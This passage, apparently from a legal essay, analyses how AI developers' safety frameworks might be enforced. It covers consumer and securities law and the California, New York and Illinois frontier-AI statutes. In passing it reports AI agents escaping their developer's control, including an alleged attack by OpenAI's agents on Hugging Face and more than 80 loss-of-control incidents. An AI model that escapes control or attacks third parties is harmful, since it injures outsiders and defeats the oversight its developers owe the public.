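A specific commitment is not puffery, whether it concerns AI or emissions. A framework with test intervals, named safeguards and publication dates gives a court more to check than "net zero by 2050" does. The objection is that the most important parts are often the least specific. A court can check whether a report appeared on time, but whether an argument for safety is "strong" is a matter of judgment on which experts disagree.

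**A promise implies that the company means to keep it.** AI developers may be worse off than companies with climate targets when they promise things about their own conduct in the next few months, such as running a test before each release. They can't argue that keeping such a promise depends on customers, suppliers or 25 years of technological progress. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model is safe, so a promise about results, such as keeping the model's risks acceptable, may depend on methods that do not exist, much as Tyson's target did. Developers can also argue that any promise that depends on what competitors do implies very little about what they will do themselves.

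The third premise is that the commitment reached consumers and mattered to their buying decisions. Few customers read a safety framework, but Coca-Cola's customers probably didn't read its sustainability report either, and the D.C. Court of Appeals still thought a curious consumer might find such statements online. People also hear companies' safety promises through the press, interviews and advertisements. But a plaintiff would need some evidence that differences between frameworks affect which chatbot people choose. Price, habit and the quality of the answers may matter much more.

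Developers can also argue that the public already knows AI could be catastrophic, because their executives have said so for years, and that a few reassuring sentences therefore cannot have deceived anyone. A similar argument defeated New York City's suit over gasoline. It works against a claim that a company hid the risk, but not against a claim that it misdescribed its safeguards, because people can know about the risk without knowing whether the safeguards work.

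The fourth premise, that somebody can sue, is the weakest for ordinary customers. If a developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, a subscriber still has the same working chatbot. The subscriber could claim to have paid extra for a safer product, but that is hard to prove, and free users paid nothing. If something goes wrong, the victims may be strangers who never read the promise. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, and the harm did not depend on what OpenAI had told its customers about monitoring.

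As in the climate cases, state attorneys general can still sue developers without an injured customer, and so can public interest groups in the District of Columbia. A climate nonprofit that has learned to use the District's statute could teach an AI safety group to do the same. New state laws on safety frameworks may also give officials a more direct way to enforce those frameworks.

### Developers with public shareholders

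A developer that sells shares to the public can face the kind of securities claims that investors brought against Enviva and Exxon. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been public for over twenty years. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on November 19, raising $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

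Anthropic's exposure is the most immediate. Its registration statement was for an initial public offering, so the safe harbor does not cover it. Buyers can sue over the statement under Section 11, but they must trace their shares to the offering, which is easiest soon afterwards, when few other shares are trading. If the statement said Anthropic had run a safety test that it had not run, a shareholder who lost money would not have to show that anyone lied.

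Anthropic seems to have protected itself with warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warnings are long, as ABC News reports in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). They should make it hard for an investor to claim that Anthropic presented its models as harmless. They would protect the company much less if it had warned that its safeguards might fail when it knew they already had.

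Investors could also complain that a developer takes safety too seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that in the filing Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" and telling investors that it would mostly not slow down unless the whole industry did. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced its pause in releases. A shareholder who lost money as a result might argue that the filing had understated the chance of a pause. Anthropic could answer that it had said in its published policy since at least July that it would strongly consider a pause even when the policy didn't require one, and it would then want the court to treat that statement as meaningful.

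## Statutes that make AI safety frameworks enforceable

The puffery defense depends on how a reasonable reader would interpret a company's words. California law lets its attorney general avoid that question for the largest AI developers. Since January 2026, these companies have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can sue over a skipped test without showing that anyone read the promise to run it. New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois will require frameworks and yearly outside audits from 2028.

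### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

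A large developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased models, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, and review it at least once a year.

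SB 53 differs from ordinary consumer law because it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. Under the Coca-Cola ruling, a company that misses a target has not misled anyone if it was really trying to reach it. But a developer that fails to run a test its framework requires has violated SB 53, even if it meant to run the test. If Anthropic's testing deadline in 2024 had been part of a framework under SB 53, its three-day delay would have been a violation, though the penalty would probably have been small because it depends on severity.

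When a large developer releases a new model, it must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements. Outsiders can then compare the company's commitments with its own account of what it did.

All of this concerns only *catastrophic risk*, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law does not cover claims that a chatbot is safe for children, so the states suing OpenAI over such claims must rely on older statutes.

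### False statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also forbidden from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The first ban covers smaller frontier developers too, but the penalty section mentions only large ones.

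The word "materially" in SB 53 leaves room for the puffery defense. A court could decide that "safety is a top priority" is too vague to inform anyone, as the Second Circuit did with Norfolk Southern's assurances. But SB 53 does not specify whose decisions a statement must matter to. If the relevant reader is a regulator or a safety researcher, details that no shopper would notice could easily be material.

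SB 53 also covers statements that have no connection with a sale, so a developer's letter to legislators counts as much as its advertising. In the climate cases, the requirement of a connection with a sale defeated New York City's claims about Exxon's image and protected most of TotalEnergies's campaign. SB 53's broader coverage creates a constitutional risk, since a developer could argue that the First Amendment protects a policy paper more strongly than an advertisement. The duty to follow the framework should be easier to defend, because it governs what the company does.

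The ban has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". Sincerity alone would have protected the directors in *Edgington*, but a developer that sincerely believes its monitoring works, without having checked, may not qualify. The exception somewhat resembles Australia's reasonable-grounds rule, except that SB 53 does not expressly require the company to produce its evidence first.

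Legislators added the exception late. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of models that developers use internally from the public disclosures. The state's Office of Emergency Services now receives confidential summaries of those assessments.

However, the exception covers only statements. If a developer misreads an unclear sentence in its own framework, skips a safeguard and announces that it has complied, its good faith might excuse the announcement, but nothing in SB 53 excuses skipping the safeguard.

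### Who can sue

Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. A single fine would hardly deter a company that expected to gain much more by releasing a model a month early, though the lawsuit might embarrass it.

Private plaintiffs may be able to enforce SB 53 indirectly through California's Unfair Competition Law. That law bans "unlawful" practices, and people can often use the ban to sue over violations of statutes that give them no right to sue. The California Supreme Court allowed this in 2013 for a federal law on bank disclosures. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the statute does not expressly rule out such suits. A subscriber would still have to show that they lost money or property.

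Plaintiffs in the climate cases rarely had internal documents before discovery, so insiders may matter more than customers in enforcing AI safety frameworks. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report their employer to the attorney general with reasonable cause to think it has violated the act. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Late amendments removed contractors from these protections, which leaves a gap if a company hires outsiders to test its models.

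SB 53 leaves other laws in force, but requiring developers to publish their frameworks could weaken some claims under those laws. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat Hewlett-Packard's ethics code as a guarantee of good conduct partly because regulators expect companies to publish such codes. A developer sued by investors could make the same argument about its framework. In a consumer suit, it could also argue that it published the framework because the law required it to, not to sell anything.

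### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is close to California's law, as is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Illinois's governor signed in July 2026. All three laws have the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same revenue threshold, and the same ban on false statements, which has the same exception in each.

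| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Required audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
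| Who can seek penalties for breaking a framework | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Private right to sue under the act | Not mentioned | Act creates none | Act creates none |

New York also sets up a developer-funded office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write rules and consider making companies publish more than the act requires. A regulator with its own staff may notice a missing test sooner than an attorney general who also handles cases such as price-fixing and robocalls.

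*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as the significant step Illinois takes beyond the other two states, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

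The audits could help plaintiffs well beyond Illinois, because a published report that a developer skipped a safeguard would give them evidence before discovery. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Vale had certificates from outside auditors for its dam at Brumadinho, but allegedly obtained them by deceit. Illinois's rules on auditor independence and access should make such deceit harder, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

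The European Union regulates the risk more directly. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include large-scale threats to public safety, and to report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Its signatories promise to write a framework, define the level of risk they will accept and send the framework to the European Commission's AI Office, though they may have to publish only a summary. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A vague framework protects a company less in the EU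 than in California, because the company must reduce the risks regardless of what it promises in the framework.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project complained that the model was high-risk and that OpenAI had released it without the required safeguards. The complaint, made within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, also accused OpenAI of violating that law.

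*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and experts indicated that the model lacked such autonomy, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure it.

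The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

A court would have to interpret the framework, much as it would a contract. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act itself liberally but has no rule for interpreting companies' frameworks. If the court rejected OpenAI's interpretation, the good-faith exception could still protect the company's statement that it had complied, but not its failure to apply the safeguards.

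The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. As of early December, no company appears to have been penalized or sued for breaking a framework, so OpenAI's reading remains untested.

Officials also turned to older laws after the far more serious attack on Hugging Face in July. In August a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. The first page of the California Attorney General's November complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still use a violation of SB 53 to show that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful" under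 the Unfair Competition Law.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes an allegation that fits a ban on misleading statements well. OpenAI allegedly acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Unless the difference comes from dates or definitions, the public figure looks like a half-truth. Under SB 53, the state would also have to connect the statement to catastrophic risk, which could be difficult because Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets, far short of $1 billion in damage. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold.

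The older law could also cost OpenAI more. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so 200 violations by each would total $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation. The total will depend heavily on how the court counts violations.

### Whether the laws reward vague frameworks

When a statute makes safety frameworks enforceable, specific promises can carry more legal risk than vague ones. A developer that promises to test every model's ability to help with biological weapons every three months, using two outside laboratories, breaks the law if it tests a day late or uses only one laboratory. A developer that promises to evaluate serious risks "at appropriate intervals" could wait a year and argue that a year was appropriate. A lawyer asked to reduce the first developer's exposure would probably start by removing the three-month deadline and the two-laboratory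 requirement.

Business groups made a similar objection to liability for climate targets, arguing that companies would stop announcing them. Large AI developers can't stay silent under these laws, because they must publish something on each of the ten subjects, but they can make their promises less precise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it later, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

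California's law does fairly little to prevent vague frameworks. The attorney general can sue over a framework that leaves out a required subject, but a developer that promises to test "at appropriate intervals" has arguably described its approach to testing. New York requires detail, which gives officials a better argument against such phrases, and the new office could support that argument with rules. But a detailed framework can still be weak. For example, a developer could easily comply with a precise commitment to test each model for one afternoon.

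Illinois relies on the auditor to find deviations from a company's framework, which would be hard if the framework only promises to do whatever seems appropriate. However, the auditor has to explain the methods behind the report and might insist on clearer criteria before signing it. Illinois does not ask the auditor to judge whether the framework would keep people safe. By contrast, the EU's Directive 2024/825 requires a company that advertises a future environmental goal to have a detailed and realistic plan.

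A developer can also loosen its framework. All three states require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. The deadline seems to run from the change itself, so for up to a month the public might be reading rules that the company no longer follows. OpenAI could apparently have rewritten the disputed condition before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex and published the change and its justification afterwards.

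A company could also limit its exposure by keeping two documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A company could put cautious promises in its compliance framework and ambitious ones in its voluntary policy, where a breach might lead only to the older arguments about puffery and intention. The attorney general could reply that the voluntary policy is also a framework under SB 53, which defines one as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer says about managing that risk in any document.

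Developers have reasons to be specific. Business customers, insurers and prospective employees may want to know what a company will do, and the leading developers published detailed frameworks before any state required them. But they wrote those frameworks when breaking a promise carried no fine, so the earlier detail is weak evidence of how specific they will be now. A better test would be to compare successive versions of the same frameworks and count the deadlines, thresholds and named safeguards that remain.

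California had already required disclosure for climate claims. Its AB 1305, in force since 2024, covers companies that operate in the state and make net-zero or carbon-neutral claims there. They must publish how they determined that the claim was accurate, how they measure interim progress and whether a third party has verified the claim. The law does not require them to have a good plan or to follow the one they describe, and a company can avoid these requirements by making no such claim. The penalty is up to $2,500 a day for each violation, capped at $500,000, which a single violation would reach after 200 days.

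The attorney general and city and county lawyers can all enforce AB 1305, but by mid-2026 no enforcement had been reported in the two and a half years since it took effect. Companies may be complying, or officials may have other priorities. SB 53 imposes a stronger duty on far fewer companies, which should make violations easier to spot, but only the attorney general can seek penalties.
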